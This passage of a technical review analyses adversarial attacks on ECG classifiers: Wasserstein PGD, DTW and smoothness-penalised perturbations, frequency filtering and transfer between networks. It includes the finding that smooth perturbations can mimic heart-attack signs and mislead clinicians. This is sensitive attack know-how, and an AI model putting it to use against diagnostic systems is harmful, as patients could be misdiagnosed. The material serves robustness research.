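The Wasserstein distance is fairly easy to use in a penalised attack. Wessell put it in place of D and let the optimiser follow its gradient. It is harder to use in a bounded attack because of the projection.

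*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) had already introduced a bounded attack for images that moves brightness between pixels. In its six-pixel example, shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but the largest possible change in L-infinity distance. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a large change in Wasserstein distance but a small one in L-infinity distance. The inputs were non-negative and summed to 1, so the Wasserstein distance was a true transport cost.

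The one-dimensional shortcut does not work for images, so Wong and colleagues approximated the projection with a modified Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the transport plan. To save time, they let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 patch around each pixel. With changes limited to the equivalent of moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced a standard network's accuracy on small colour photographs from 94.7% to 3%.

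Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to time series, using the closed form. Each round of their Wasserstein PGD has three operations:

1. Take a gradient step that raises the network's error, as in any PGD attack.
2. Clip the change at each sample to an L-infinity limit.
3. If the beat is outside the Wasserstein limit, move it down the gradient of the Wasserstein distance until it is inside, or give up after a set number of steps.

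They call the second and third operations a two-step projection, and they also tested a direct version without the clip.

In the third operation, the gradient at sample j under the printed formula is the number of positive running sums from j to the end of the beat, minus the number of negative ones. For the constant offset of 0.1, every running sum is positive, so the gradient is 96 at the first sample and 1 at the last. With a step size of 0.001, the first descent step lowers the first sample by 0.096 and the last by 0.001. This tilts the offset, whereas scaling the whole perturbation down would keep it level.

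An exact projection would find the point inside the limit that lies nearest to the current altered beat. The descent stops at the first point it reaches inside the limit, which depends on the size and number of the steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the exact projection. (The definition they print asks for the point nearest to the clean beat, which would always be the clean beat itself. They presumably meant the altered one.)

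Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approximate projection that Wong and colleagues had used. They generated two random vectors 0.797 apart and projected one to within 0.5 of the other. An exact projection would have left them 0.5 apart, but the approximate one left them between 0.267 and 0.437 apart, depending on a smoothing setting. It moved the vector further than necessary, which left part of the attacker's allowed distance unused.

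On a residual network for the same kind of photographs, the attack with the approximate projection left accuracy at 65.6%, while the best attack by Wu and colleagues reduced it to 3.4% within the same limit. The ECG method uses a different approximation, and nobody has published a comparable test of it, but the gap on images suggests that success rates from Wasserstein PGD may be well below what an attacker could achieve.

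### Why the attack also clips

A Wasserstein limit by itself only weakly restricts the height of a change. Under the printed formula, a limit of 0.69 allows changes of +0.69 and −0.69 at neighbouring samples. Adding an L-infinity limit of 0.1 reduces that pair to +0.1 and −0.1, which uses only 0.1 of the Wasserstein limit. The attacker can use the rest for similar small pairs elsewhere in the beat, but not for a taller one. Wong and colleagues noticed the same weakness in images, where a small Wasserstein limit can still let all the brightness at one pixel move to its neighbours.

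Wang and colleagues give a different reason for the clip, which is that it gives the descent a better starting point. They argue that without it, the search can be slow and end at a poor solution. They plot two successful adversarial examples, one with the clip and one without, both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99. The one with the clip is visibly closer to the original beat, as the jag argument predicts, though this is only one beat. The two-step version, which includes the clip, also had a higher success rate in general.

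The finished example can exceed the L-infinity limit because the Wasserstein descent comes after the clip. Suppose a five-sample signal has changes of −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, all at the limit of 0.1. The running sums are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, three positive and one negative, so the gradient at the first sample is 3 − 1 = 2. A descent step of size 0.01 moves that sample's change from −0.1 to −0.12, outside the limit. The next round would clip it again, but the last round ends with a descent. Anyone reporting such an attack should measure the final L-infinity distance rather than quote the clipping limit.

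Wessell's penalised Wasserstein attack has no clip. A mixed version of it has a similar effect, by replacing the distance with

D = (1 − α) · L2 + α · W

where α runs from 0 (only L2) to 1 (only Wasserstein). The L2 term charges for the height of a jag even when the running sum barely registers it. With α = 0.5 and the printed formula, the neighbouring pair costs about 0.83 and the constant offset about 233, so the Wasserstein term still dominates whenever the changes fail to cancel. A given α therefore has no fixed meaning until we know how the code scales the two distances.

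### What the extra step costs in time

Computing the running-sum distance takes one pass through the beat, and computing its gradient takes one more. The extra time comes from repeating the descent in every round of the attack. For comparison, the image method of Wong and colleagues typically needed 30 to 40 iterations per projection on colour photographs, at about 0.02 seconds per iteration for a batch of 100 images.

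Wang and colleagues measured the average time to generate one adversarial example against the CNN and the FCN on ECG200 and ECG5000. Wasserstein PGD was slower than L-infinity PGD, and the difference depended on the ratio of the Wasserstein limit to the L-infinity limit. When the ratio approached 1, the extra time was negligible. They are inconsistent about when running times are long, saying in one sentence that this happens when the ratio is large and in another that it happens when the ratio is near 0. The second statement fits the algorithm better, because the descent has further to go to meet a tighter Wasserstein limit. They also write that the search tends to become random near 0, even with the clip.

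The negligible effect of the Wasserstein limit at a ratio of 1 also suggests how the distance was scaled. Under the printed formula, a beat clipped to changes of 0.1 can have a Wasserstein distance as high as 465.6, so bringing it down to 0.1 could take a long descent. The version based on voltage values never exceeds the L-infinity distance, so with equal limits every clipped beat would already satisfy the Wasserstein limit and need no descent. However, the two examples plotted at a distance of 0.99 don't fit that explanation well. Their voltages would have to differ from the original by about a standard deviation on average, yet one of them looks close to the clean beat. The experiments may not all have used the same scale.

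## Distances built around the shape of the curve

The L2, L-infinity and Wasserstein distances all measure how much a signal changes. A person comparing two plotted lines pays more attention to their overall shape, so several researchers have designed attacks around shape. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which people ranked line plots by similarity. Dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses time before comparing two signals, matched people's rankings more closely than Euclidean (L2) distance did.

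### Stretching time before comparing

DTW matches every sample of one beat to at least one sample of the other, keeping both in order, and adds up the differences between matched samples. One sample may match several. The DTW distance is the total for the cheapest matching, and for beats x and z it comes from filling in a table C:

C(i, k) = d(xᵢ, zₖ) + min( C(i−1, k), C(i, k−1), C(i−1, k−1) )

Here d is the difference between two samples, absolute or squared, and the last entry of the table is the distance.

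The signal (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0) and a copy delayed by one sample, (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0), have an L2 distance of √10, or about 3.16. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the first 0 of the original to both opening zeros of the copy, the 1, 3 and 1 to their counterparts, and the two closing zeros to the copy's last one. The values in every matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is zero. Likewise, shifting a QRS complex along a flat baseline by any amount leaves the DTW distance at zero.

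A limit on DTW distance therefore allows medically important changes. If the baseline between beats is flat, a strip with evenly spaced beats and one with the irregular spacing of atrial fibrillation can have a DTW distance near zero. An attack could then change the rhythm itself, and the network's new answer would be correct.

DTW is also awkward to optimise, because its gradient jumps whenever a different matching becomes the one with the smallest total distance. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, but it still has to fill the whole table, which has 81 million entries for a 9,000-sample strip. Chen and colleagues measured 12.28 seconds of processor time per iteration with soft-DTW, against 0.05 seconds with L2. One adversarial example takes hundreds of iterations, and 300 would take about an hour with soft-DTW and 15 seconds with L2. The soft-DTW example they plotted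 also had suspicious spikes.

Belkhouja and colleagues avoid most of this computation by choosing a matching at random and keeping it fixed. DTW uses the matching with the smallest total, so the total for any other matching is at least as large. An attack that keeps the fixed matching's total below a limit therefore also keeps the DTW distance below it. The computing time then grows in proportion to the signal's length rather than to the square of its length.

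The attack by Belkhouja and colleagues minimises a misclassification term, plus half the distance under the random matching, minus half the distance under the ordinary sample-by-sample matching. Subtracting the last term pushes the search towards beats that are far from the original in L2 distance, which an L2 attack would miss. If the random matching pairs sample 20 of the original beat with sample 22 of the altered one, the distance between that pair is smallest when sample 22 takes the old value of sample 20, so the attack tends to warp the beat along the chosen matching. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude matchings that pair a few samples with very many, because these produced signals that no longer resembled the original. The exclusion also limits how far a feature can move.

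They prove that, for the same limit, the set of signals allowed by DTW strictly contains the set allowed by the squared L2 distance. DTW takes the minimum over many matchings, including the sample-by-sample matching that gives the squared L2 distance, so the DTW distance is never larger. Some warped signals also have a small DTW distance but a large L2 distance. The proof requires d to be the squared difference. With absolute differences, adding 0.1 to every sample of a flat 96-sample signal gives a DTW distance of 9.6 but a squared L2 distance of only 0.96, so a limit of 1 would allow the change under squared L2 but not under DTW.

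The theorem has no bearing on how visible a perturbation is. A distance defined as half of L2 would also allow a strictly larger set of signals than L2 at the same limit, but it would match human perception no better. A plot of one dataset supports DTW better, because its classes separate more cleanly under DTW than under L2. A signal that stays close to the original in DTW is then more likely to keep its true class.

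DTW can also measure attacks after they have been generated, and Wessell recorded it this way without minimising it. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) used it to compare their attack with PGD. TSFool attacks recurrent networks, which read a series one sample at a time. It searches for beats that the network already misclassifies even though they resemble their true class, then moves a similar, correctly classified beat towards one of them until the label changes.

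On ECG200, the average DTW distance between original and altered beats was 0.6397 for TSFool and 1.1685 for PGD. The quality of the perturbations is not the only reason TSFool's distance is 45% lower. PGD's distance depends heavily on the limit the attacker sets, and TSFool selects beats that are already close to an existing error.

### Penalising roughness

Chen and colleagues wanted something that captured shape as DTW does but cost no more than L2. Their smoothness distance takes the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation and computes their variance:

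S(δ) = variance of (δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁)

If a perturbation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the differences between neighboring samples alternate between −0.2 and +0.2, and the smoothness distance is about 0.04. A constant offset has a smoothness distance of 0 because all its differences are zero, which is appropriate because it leaves the beat's shape intact. One iteration takes 0.05 seconds, the same as for L2.

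A perturbation with a distance of 0 can have a constant slope, although Chen and colleagues write that it must be constant. If it rises by 0.02 at every sample, the differences between samples are identical and their variance is zero, yet it raises the end of a 96-sample beat by 1.9 standard deviations relative to the start. Chen and colleagues also keep the altered recording's mean at 0 and its variance at 1, which rules out a constant offset but not every tilt.

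Large smooth changes also have a small smoothness distance. On a 96-sample beat, a rounded bump half a standard deviation high and 20 samples wide has a distance of 0.0006, about a sixtieth of the zigzag's, although it is five times as tall. Isolated spikes have a small distance on long recordings because the variance averages over the whole recording. On 9,000 samples, a single spike 13 standard deviations high has the same smoothness distance as a zigzag of ±0.1 from end to end.

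A second version adds 0.01 times the squared L2 distance to penalize height. This raises the bump's score to 0.019, compared with 0.050 for the zigzag.

Chen and colleagues used these distances in penalised, targeted attacks on a ResNet trained on the 2017 PhysioNet recordings. The lowest success rate for any pair of original and target classes was 95.0% with L2, 99.72% with smoothness and 100% with the combination. In the example they plotted, the L2 attack left small consecutive peaks in several places, which they call almost impossible in a cardiac rhythm, while the smoothness attack changed the signal gradually.

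### Smoothing inside the attack

Han and colleagues had the same aim but built the smoothing into the perturbation itself. Their smooth adversarial perturbation starts from a freely chosen signal θ and passes it through several Gaussian kernels, each of which replaces a sample with a weighted average of its neighbours:

δ = average of (θ ∗ K₁, θ ∗ K₂, …, θ ∗ K₅)

The star stands for this moving average. The five kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples wide, with standard deviations from 1 to 10 samples. PGD then changes θ, and the network receives only the smoothed result. Han and colleagues began with the output of their ordinary PGD attack and ran 40 more steps on θ, with the same limit of 10.

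The kernel weights are positive and sum to 1, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±10. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, the averaging reduces its amplitude to about 4% of the original. It also spreads a sudden jump in θ over as many as 19 samples, or about 63 milliseconds at 300 samples per second. This removes the vertical edges of PGD's square waves.

Smoothing a perturbation after the attack is simpler than smoothing it during the search, but it could remove the changes that fooled the network. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, compared the two approaches for universal perturbations on twelve-lead ECGs. On the network used to compute the perturbation, smoothing during the search succeeded 82.46% of the time, and smoothing afterwards 80.27%. On a ResNet not used in the search, the rates were 58.09% and 16.60%. On a third network, smoothing afterwards did slightly better. The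 two attacks also used different search algorithms, so smoothing alone may not explain the large gap on the ResNet.

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses Han and colleagues' smoothing method for ECGs of children with congenital heart disease. It also argues for altering an encoded version of the ECG, which a decoder turns back into a waveform, because changes to the raw signal often look physiologically implausible.

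### Slow waves and fast waves

The smoothness distance and the running-sum Wasserstein distance respond in opposite ways to a perturbation's frequency. For a sine wave of height 0.1 added to a 96-sample beat, going from 2 full cycles to 12 lowers the Wasserstein distance from 73 to 11.6 and raises the smoothness distance from 0.00009 to 0.0029. The L2 distance stays at 0.69 and the L-infinity distance at 0.1.

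The running sum of a slow wave builds up for half a cycle before the wave reverses, so its height grows in proportion to the length of the cycle. Neighbouring samples of a fast wave differ more, in proportion to the frequency, and the variance squares those differences. Making the wave six times faster therefore divides the Wasserstein distance by about 6 and multiplies the smoothness distance by about 36. (The exact figures above differ slightly because the signal has a limited number of samples.)

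The perturbations from the earlier sections show nearly the same reversal. All five have an L2 distance of about 0.98.

| Perturbation | Running-sum Wasserstein | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.69 and −0.69 at two neighbouring samples | 0.69 | 0.030 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 at alternate samples | 4.8 | 0.040 |
| 0.98 at sample 48 only | 48 | 0.020 |
| +0.1 for 48 samples, then −0.1 for 48 | 230 | 0.0004 |
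| +0.1 at every sample | 466 | 0 |

Minimising the Wasserstein distance favours rapid changes that cancel out, while minimising the smoothness distance favours slow drifts. Yet proponents of each distance argue that it is closer to how people see. Wang and colleagues plot two ECG signals that look alike and are close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in L1. They also plot two curves that are both at an L-infinity distance of 2.88 from a third, although one looks much further from it. Chen and colleagues argue that a smoother perturbation is more likely to preserve the pattern of the original.

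Both claims can hold for the examples used to support them. A small delay has a modest Wasserstein distance, a constant offset has a smoothness distance of zero, and both changes are hard to see. The two distances differ on the many other perturbations an optimiser could choose. The contrast also assumes that the Emory attacks used the printed running-sum formula, but their reported figures make that doubtful.

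### Which changes people notice

Researchers also disagree about frequency. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) hold that people notice slow changes, such as a shift in level, more readily than fast oscillation. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates on the segment that best separates one class from the others, though it spans half the series, and makes changes a tenth as large elsewhere. The attack then writes the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves, deletes the slowest quarter of them, and rescales the rest to restore the L2 distance.

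At 125 samples per second, that step removes everything below 15.6 hertz (cycles per second). Jia and Liao do almost the opposite. They keep only frequencies below 15 hertz and smooth over 50 milliseconds, because they believe experts see fast noise as non-biological "jitter". Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also think abrupt changes make an attack noticeable.

Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack against three classifiers on three UCR datasets, one each of heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds. They measured success rate, L2 distance, DTW distance and the size of the low-frequency part of the perturbation. On the heartbeats, against a convolutional classifier called TCN, SFAttack succeeded 83.47% of the time and PGD 84.63%. SFAttack had a smaller L2 distance (10.34 compared with 13.28) and a smaller low-frequency score (2.27 compared with 4.10).

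They did not ask anyone to look at the results. Their claim about visibility rests on intuition and on earlier work, mostly with images. The low-frequency score cannot support it, because the attack deletes low frequencies by design. With a different classifier, InceptionTime, leaving out the deletion step raised the score from 2.41 to 5.39 and barely changed the success rate. (If the score used the attack's own cutoff, SFAttack would score exactly zero, so the measure must use some other definition.)

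The L2 figures are also hard to interpret. The paper gives a budget of 0.25 for every attack. A sign step of that size has an L2 distance of 2.9 on a 136-sample beat, but the paper reports 15.82 for that attack on TCN. A series would need about 4,000 samples to reach 15.82 with the same step. The table may still rank the attacks fairly, but we can't use it to judge how large the changes would look on a plotted beat.

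Gu and colleagues also offer a theorem, false as stated, that an L2 step contains less low-frequency content than a sign step of the same L2 length. With four samples, only the constant part of a step counts as low frequency under their cutoff. If the gradient is (3, −1, 3, −1), the sign step is (1, −1, 1, −1), which has no constant part. The L2 step points along the gradient, whose average is 1, so it has a constant part.

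Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have better evidence, because they showed their altered ECGs to people, who generally found the smoother ones less suspicious or closer to the original. Jia and Liao mention an assessment by cardiologists but give no figures, and the assessment concerned how large a smooth change could be, not whether fast noise stands out. *CPR* (2025), from the same group, cites Han and colleagues as having shown that high-frequency noise is easy to detect. This overstates their result, because the experiment only compared smoothed perturbations with those of ordinary PGD.

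Ordinary PGD produces square waves, which contain both low and high frequencies. A sine wave at the fundamental frequency carries 81% of a square wave's energy, and higher-frequency waves carry the other 19% and form the sharp corners. Gu and colleagues call these square waves a low-frequency artefact, while Jia and Liao call the same waves a high-frequency one. SFAttack removes the flat stretches of a low-frequency square wave, and Gaussian smoothing rounds off its edges.

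None of these studies showed people a purely fast perturbation and a purely slow one of the same size. A tiny zigzag over the whole beat might well pass for recording noise, although a device's filters might remove it. But high frequency alone does not hide a change. Wang, Du and colleagues altered a single sample of an ECG200 beat by 37.72%, and the spike was obvious. Removing the slowest quarter of the cosine waves would still leave such a spike at roughly three quarters of its height.

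Slow changes carry a different risk, because they can look like disease. Jia and Liao allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in others. Although they set no target label, 90.2% of their successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack. The perturbation raised the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave), and a raised ST segment is a real sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao intended this change to be visible and to mislead clinicians as well. By the usual standard, an adversarial example should still look like its original class to a person, but one made with this kind of smooth perturbation may not.

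A perturbation's frequency affects the network as well as the viewer. Tiwari found in *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* that perturbations between 0 and 5 hertz reduced the performance of ECG classifiers most steeply. The running-sum Wasserstein distance penalizes changes in this range most, and SFAttack removes them. SFAttack still succeeded on more than 82% of the heartbeats with every classifier, so fast changes can be enough to cause misclassification.

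## Success rates across MLPs, convolutional networks and residual networks

An attack's success rate depends on the network as well as the distance. Wessell ran the same procedure against an MLP, a CNN, an FCN and a ResNet, and concluded that the MLP was always the hardest to attack. Ranked by the perturbation sizes in the same thesis, however, the MLP was the easiest to fool on ECG200, and the FCN was the hardest on all three datasets.

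### Wessell's experiment

Wessell tested all 48 combinations of three datasets, four networks and four distance functions (L2, L-infinity, Wasserstein and the mixture of L2 and Wasserstein), running each combination with different values of the success weight c. Each run used 100 test beats, which were the whole test set for ECG200 and a random sample for the other two datasets. The attack added random noise to each beat, then adjusted the noise in 50 steps to reduce the sum of the distance and c times the misclassification term.

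The optimiser was Adam, which divides each sample's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Each step therefore moves a sample by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, whether the gradient is large or small. So c mainly changes the direction of a step and has little effect on its length, although Wessell writes that a low c leads to very small steps towards the target class and a high c to greedy ones.

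A penalised attack has no distance limit, so its success rate should approach 100% once c is large enough. It did so for most combinations. (A perfect score on a random sample of 100 beats is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.)

The clearest exception was the MLP on ECG5000, for which the thesis reports inconsistent success rates. A footnote to the success curves gives about 70% for L-infinity and 80% for L2, both at c of roughly 20, but an appendix gives 70% for both. The text beside the curves gives 90% for the Wasserstein attack. Wessell later writes that L2 and L-infinity attacks on the MLP could not reach 100%, while attacks with a Wasserstein term could. This claim appears in a discussion of ECG200, so it may not apply to ECG5000, but Wessell does not specify the dataset.

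With 100 beats per run, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points at a success rate of 70% and 3 points at 90%. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between 70% and 80%, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 70% and 90%.

### Why the Wasserstein attack needed a smaller c

Wessell tried values of c up to 20, and the L2 and L-infinity attacks on the ECG5000 MLP reached their best rates near that limit, so their success may still have been rising when the search ended.

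As c grows, the distance term matters less. In the limit, all three attacks simply take 50 Adam steps to minimise the misclassification term, so their success rates should be the same apart from the effect of the random starting noise. Since the Wasserstein attack reached 90%, the success rates of the other two would probably have risen further with a larger c.

On every dataset and network, the Wasserstein attack reached high success rates at a much lower c than the L2 and L-infinity attacks. Wessell had no explanation for this, but it could be due to the units of the distance. Minimising D + c · f gives the same altered beat as minimising D/10 + (c/10) · f, so dividing a distance by ten also divides the required c by ten.

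For example, adding 0.1 to every sample of an ECG200 beat gives an L2 distance of 0.98 and a voltage-based Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The voltage-based version fits the thesis's figures better than the printed formula does. If the code used these two distances, the Wasserstein penalty for this change would be about a tenth of the L2 penalty, so a much smaller c would outweigh it.

The same effect could explain the mixed attack's results. Wessell tried seven values of α, the weight of the Wasserstein term, and found that success tended to rise with α with c fixed. If the Wasserstein term is smaller, raising α weakens the penalty, which has much the same effect as raising c.

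Wessell suggests that a low c could help a real attacker who has no time to search for a suitable value, but dividing the L2 distance by a constant could give the same benefit.

### Ranking the networks by perturbation size

Wessell also recorded the size of the successful perturbations, using runs with success rates between 89% and 95% where possible. The table gives the results for the L2 attack. The thesis labels these figures L2 distances, but they are more likely average squared changes per sample, for the reason given earlier.

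| Dataset | MLP | CNN | ResNet | FCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECG200 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.079 |
| ECGFiveDays | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.042 |
| ECG5000 | 0.114 (at about 70% success) | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.221 |

Taking square roots gives a typical change per sample. On ECG200, this is 0.07 standard deviations for the MLP and 0.28 for the FCN, so the attack had to change the beat four times as much to fool the FCN. On ECGFiveDays, the MLP and the ResNet tie for the smallest change. ECG5000 is the only dataset where fooling the MLP takes a larger change than fooling the CNN or the ResNet.

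The L-infinity attack produces similar results. The MLP has the smallest average squared change on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, and the FCN has the largest on all three datasets.

The ECG5000 figure for the MLP is probably too low for a fair comparison. Wessell averaged only over beats that fooled the network, and at 70% success this leaves out the hardest 30%. At 90% success the MLP's figure would be higher and might approach the FCN's.

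Beats that the network already misclassified could lower the average change, because they may need no change. The CNN gets 17% of ECG200 beats wrong without an attack. If those beats counted as successes with a change of zero, leaving them out would raise the CNN's average from 0.012 to about 0.015. The same correction would raise the MLP's average from 0.005 to about 0.0055, so the MLP's would still be lower.

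The FCN averages over the whole beat, which dilutes any local change and may be why it needs such large perturbations. Wessell mentions no such averaging in the ResNet. But the two networks also differ in their shortcuts and numbers of filters, so comparing them cannot show whether the averaging is the cause.

### Why c and size give different rankings

Suppose the correct label's logit exceeds the target's by g, and each unit of L2 distance in the best direction reduces that gap by s. The label then changes at a distance of r = g/s.

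A penalised attack that uses the L2 distance minimises

r + c · (g − s · r)

until the lead reaches zero. Moving one unit further adds 1 to the first term and subtracts c · s from the second, so the attack makes progress only if c is greater than 1/s. With the squared L2 distance, the quantity to minimise is r² + c · (g − s · r), which is lowest at r = c · s/2. This reaches the required distance g/s when c is 2g/s².

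The table applies these formulas to two invented networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of the correct logit, g | 1 | 20 |
| Reduction per unit of distance, s | 2 | 10 |
| L2 distance needed, g/s | 0.5 | 2 |
| c needed with an L2 penalty, 1/s | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c needed with a squared L2 penalty, 2g/s² | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under both penalties, the attack requires a larger c for Network A than for the other network, but a change a quarter as large is enough to fool Network A. Its larger c makes it look harder to attack, as the MLP did in Wessell's curves.

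Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its predictions and the smallest successful perturbations unchanged, but reduces the c an attacker needs to a tenth. The value of c therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale produced by training. It can help tune an attack on one network, but it is a poor measure for comparing several.

These formulas approximate the logits as linear functions of the distance. Under either penalty, they imply that a network that needs a large c and a small change has a small lead g. On ECG200, the MLP's correct logit therefore probably led by less than those of the other networks, so a small change was enough to change the prediction.

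### Dropout and the number of steps

Wessell was surprised that the MLP seemed hard to attack despite having no defence, and suggested dropout as one possible reason. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The MLP drops 10% of its inputs and 20% to 30% of the units in later layers. The other three networks have no dropout.

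Dropout is normally switched off after training. The attacker faces a fixed network with exact gradients, so dropout could matter only through its effect on the trained weights. It might have led to smaller logits, for example, which would raise the required c without making the network harder to fool. The perturbation sizes on ECG200 fit this explanation better than the explanation that the MLP is robust.

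The networks also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dropout. Unlike the FCN and the ResNet, the MLP has no convolutions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. Training the same MLP with and without dropout would test the effect directly.

The attack may also have failed on some ECG5000 samples because it ran out of steps. Fifty steps of about 0.01 can move a sample by at most about half a standard deviation. This limit would rarely matter on ECG200, where the typical change to fool the MLP was 0.07. On ECG5000 the typical change was 0.34, close enough to the maximum that the step limit could have prevented some successes.

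But the step count cannot be the whole explanation. The Wasserstein attack fooled the same MLP on about 90% of beats with the same number of steps, so the cap can account for at most the remaining 10%. The L2 attack also made a much larger typical change on the ECG5000 FCN (0.47) than on the MLP, and still succeeded about 90% of the time.

The exact cap is uncertain because the printed algorithm does not match the results. In the pseudocode, the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. Removing at most 0.5 from each sample would leave an average squared change of about 0.42, but the thesis reports values as low as 0.003. The experiments must have used weaker starting noise, larger steps or more steps than the pseudocode specifies.

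A preliminary test on spoken digits raises the same concern. Wessell attacked a CNN that was 96.6% accurate, and the best success rates were 69% with L2 and 77% with either the Wasserstein or the mixed distance. The recordings consisted of 16-bit integers, whose values can reach the tens of thousands. If the attack used the same settings as for the ECGs, 50 steps could change a sample by only half an integer unit. Wessell suspects that the integer format caused scaling problems and that the attack needed more tuning.

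A study of a single network shows the effect of search effort more clearly. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* (2022), Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli attacked a 16-block residual network trained on the 2017 PhysioNet recordings. They used HopSkipJumpAttack, a black-box method that needs only the network's final label. It starts from a recording with a different label and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Every result is therefore misclassified from the start, and further effort only makes the perturbation smaller.

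| Queries allowed | Median L2 distance | Smallest L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The median fell by more than half although the network stayed the same (the 10,000-query batch had only 19 examples, compared with 88 to 97 in the others). Ranking networks by perturbation size is therefore reliable only if the search has come close to the smallest perturbation for each network, and fifty steps may be enough for one network but not for another.

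### Success rates for Wasserstein PGD

Wang and colleagues attacked the same four kinds of network on the same datasets with a bounded attack, and their success rates varied more. The best rates for Wasserstein PGD were 100% on ECG5000, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. ECG5000 was the easiest dataset to attack, whereas in Wessell's experiment every network took a larger perturbation to fool on ECG5000 than on either of the other datasets.

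The attackers' goals could explain this reversal. Wang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, which can succeed with any of four wrong labels on ECG5000 but only one on the other two datasets. Suppose a beat would have to move by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 or 1.2 to reach each of the four wrong labels. An untargeted attack needs only 0.4, while an attack with a randomly chosen target needs 0.8 on average. Wessell's attack was targeted, so the extra classes did not give it this advantage.

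Wang and colleagues mention the number of labels but also argue that the ECG5000 classes overlap more. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which places similar beats close together on a plane. The ECG200 classes look better separated in this plot. However, t-SNE doesn't show the boundaries that a network has learned. The networks were also more accurate on ECG5000 than on ECG200, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlapping classes make ECG5000 the easier target.

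When Wang and colleagues raised the L-infinity limit and kept the Wasserstein limit fixed, the attack success rate first rose and then levelled off or fell. The fall was clearest on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays. Success also eventually fell when they raised the Wasserstein limit and kept the L-infinity limit fixed.

A perfect attack that fools the classifier on a beat at a limit of 0.1 would also fool it at 0.2, because every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. An attack that succeeds at 0.1 but not at 0.2 has therefore failed to find a solution that was still available. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the search becomes ineffective when the space is too large.

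The two-step projection could explain why the success rate falls as the L-infinity limit grows. With a larger limit, the clipped beat can start further outside the Wasserstein limit, so the descent that follows is more likely to run out of steps. Keeping the successful examples found at smaller limits would be a simple way to prevent the drop. The rates of 62% and 74% are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable the networks are.

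The same reasoning applies to the paper's comparison with ordinary L-infinity PGD. To compare the two attacks at the same scale, Wang and colleagues set the limit for L-infinity PGD to the largest L-infinity distance among the Wasserstein examples. Wasserstein PGD had the higher success rate in most settings, and they conclude that it is the more effective attack.

Every Wasserstein example also lies within the L-infinity limit, so a perfect L-infinity attack would succeed on at least as many beats. The result shows that L-infinity PGD missed solutions that Wasserstein PGD found. This may make Wasserstein PGD a useful search method, but it cannot show that networks are more vulnerable under a Wasserstein limit.

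### Carrying a perturbation to another network

All the rates so far come from attacks tested on the same network whose gradients or outputs were used to build them. Jia and Liao instead computed one universal perturbation on a CNN and added it to recordings given to other networks. The CNN's data came from PTB-XL, a database of twelve-lead ECGs. The table gives the full results for smoothing the perturbation during the search and for smoothing it afterwards.

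| Target network | Database | Smoothed during search | Smoothed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN (source) | PTB-XL | 82.46% | 80.27% |
| ResNet | PTB-XL | 58.09% | 16.60% |
| Convolution-transformer hybrid | PTB-XL | 30.95% | 34.78% |
| CNN | CPSC2018 | 29.20% | 25.26% |
| CNN | Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.38% | 31.12% |

The hybrid uses convolutions to pick out local shapes and then a transformer to relate every part of the recording to every other part. The perturbation fooled the ResNet nearly twice as often as the hybrid when it was smoothed during the search, but fooled the hybrid about twice as often as the ResNet when it was smoothed afterwards. A low transfer rate does not mean that a direct attack would fail, because the rate depends on how well a perturbation made for one network matches the weaknesses of another.

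In *CPR*, smooth perturbations of the kind that Han and colleagues devised lowered the F1 score of another residual network, an 18-layer ResNet, from 0.796 to 0.532 on PTB-XL. (The F1 score combines the share of a network's positive diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.) This drop shows that residual networks have no general protection against smooth perturbations, although it can't be ranked with the success rates because it is a different measure.

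With smoothing during the search, changing the database reduced the success rate more than replacing the CNN with a ResNet did. With smoothing afterwards, the ResNet had the lowest rate. A perturbation computed from the Chapman-Shaoxing recordings was even less successful, fooling only 8.41% of cases on CPSC2018. Jia and Liao attribute this to noise in the Chapman-Shaoxing data, which may have trained the source network to ignore small fluctuations, leaving the attack less to exploit. Adding similar noise to the PTB-XL recordings would test that explanation.

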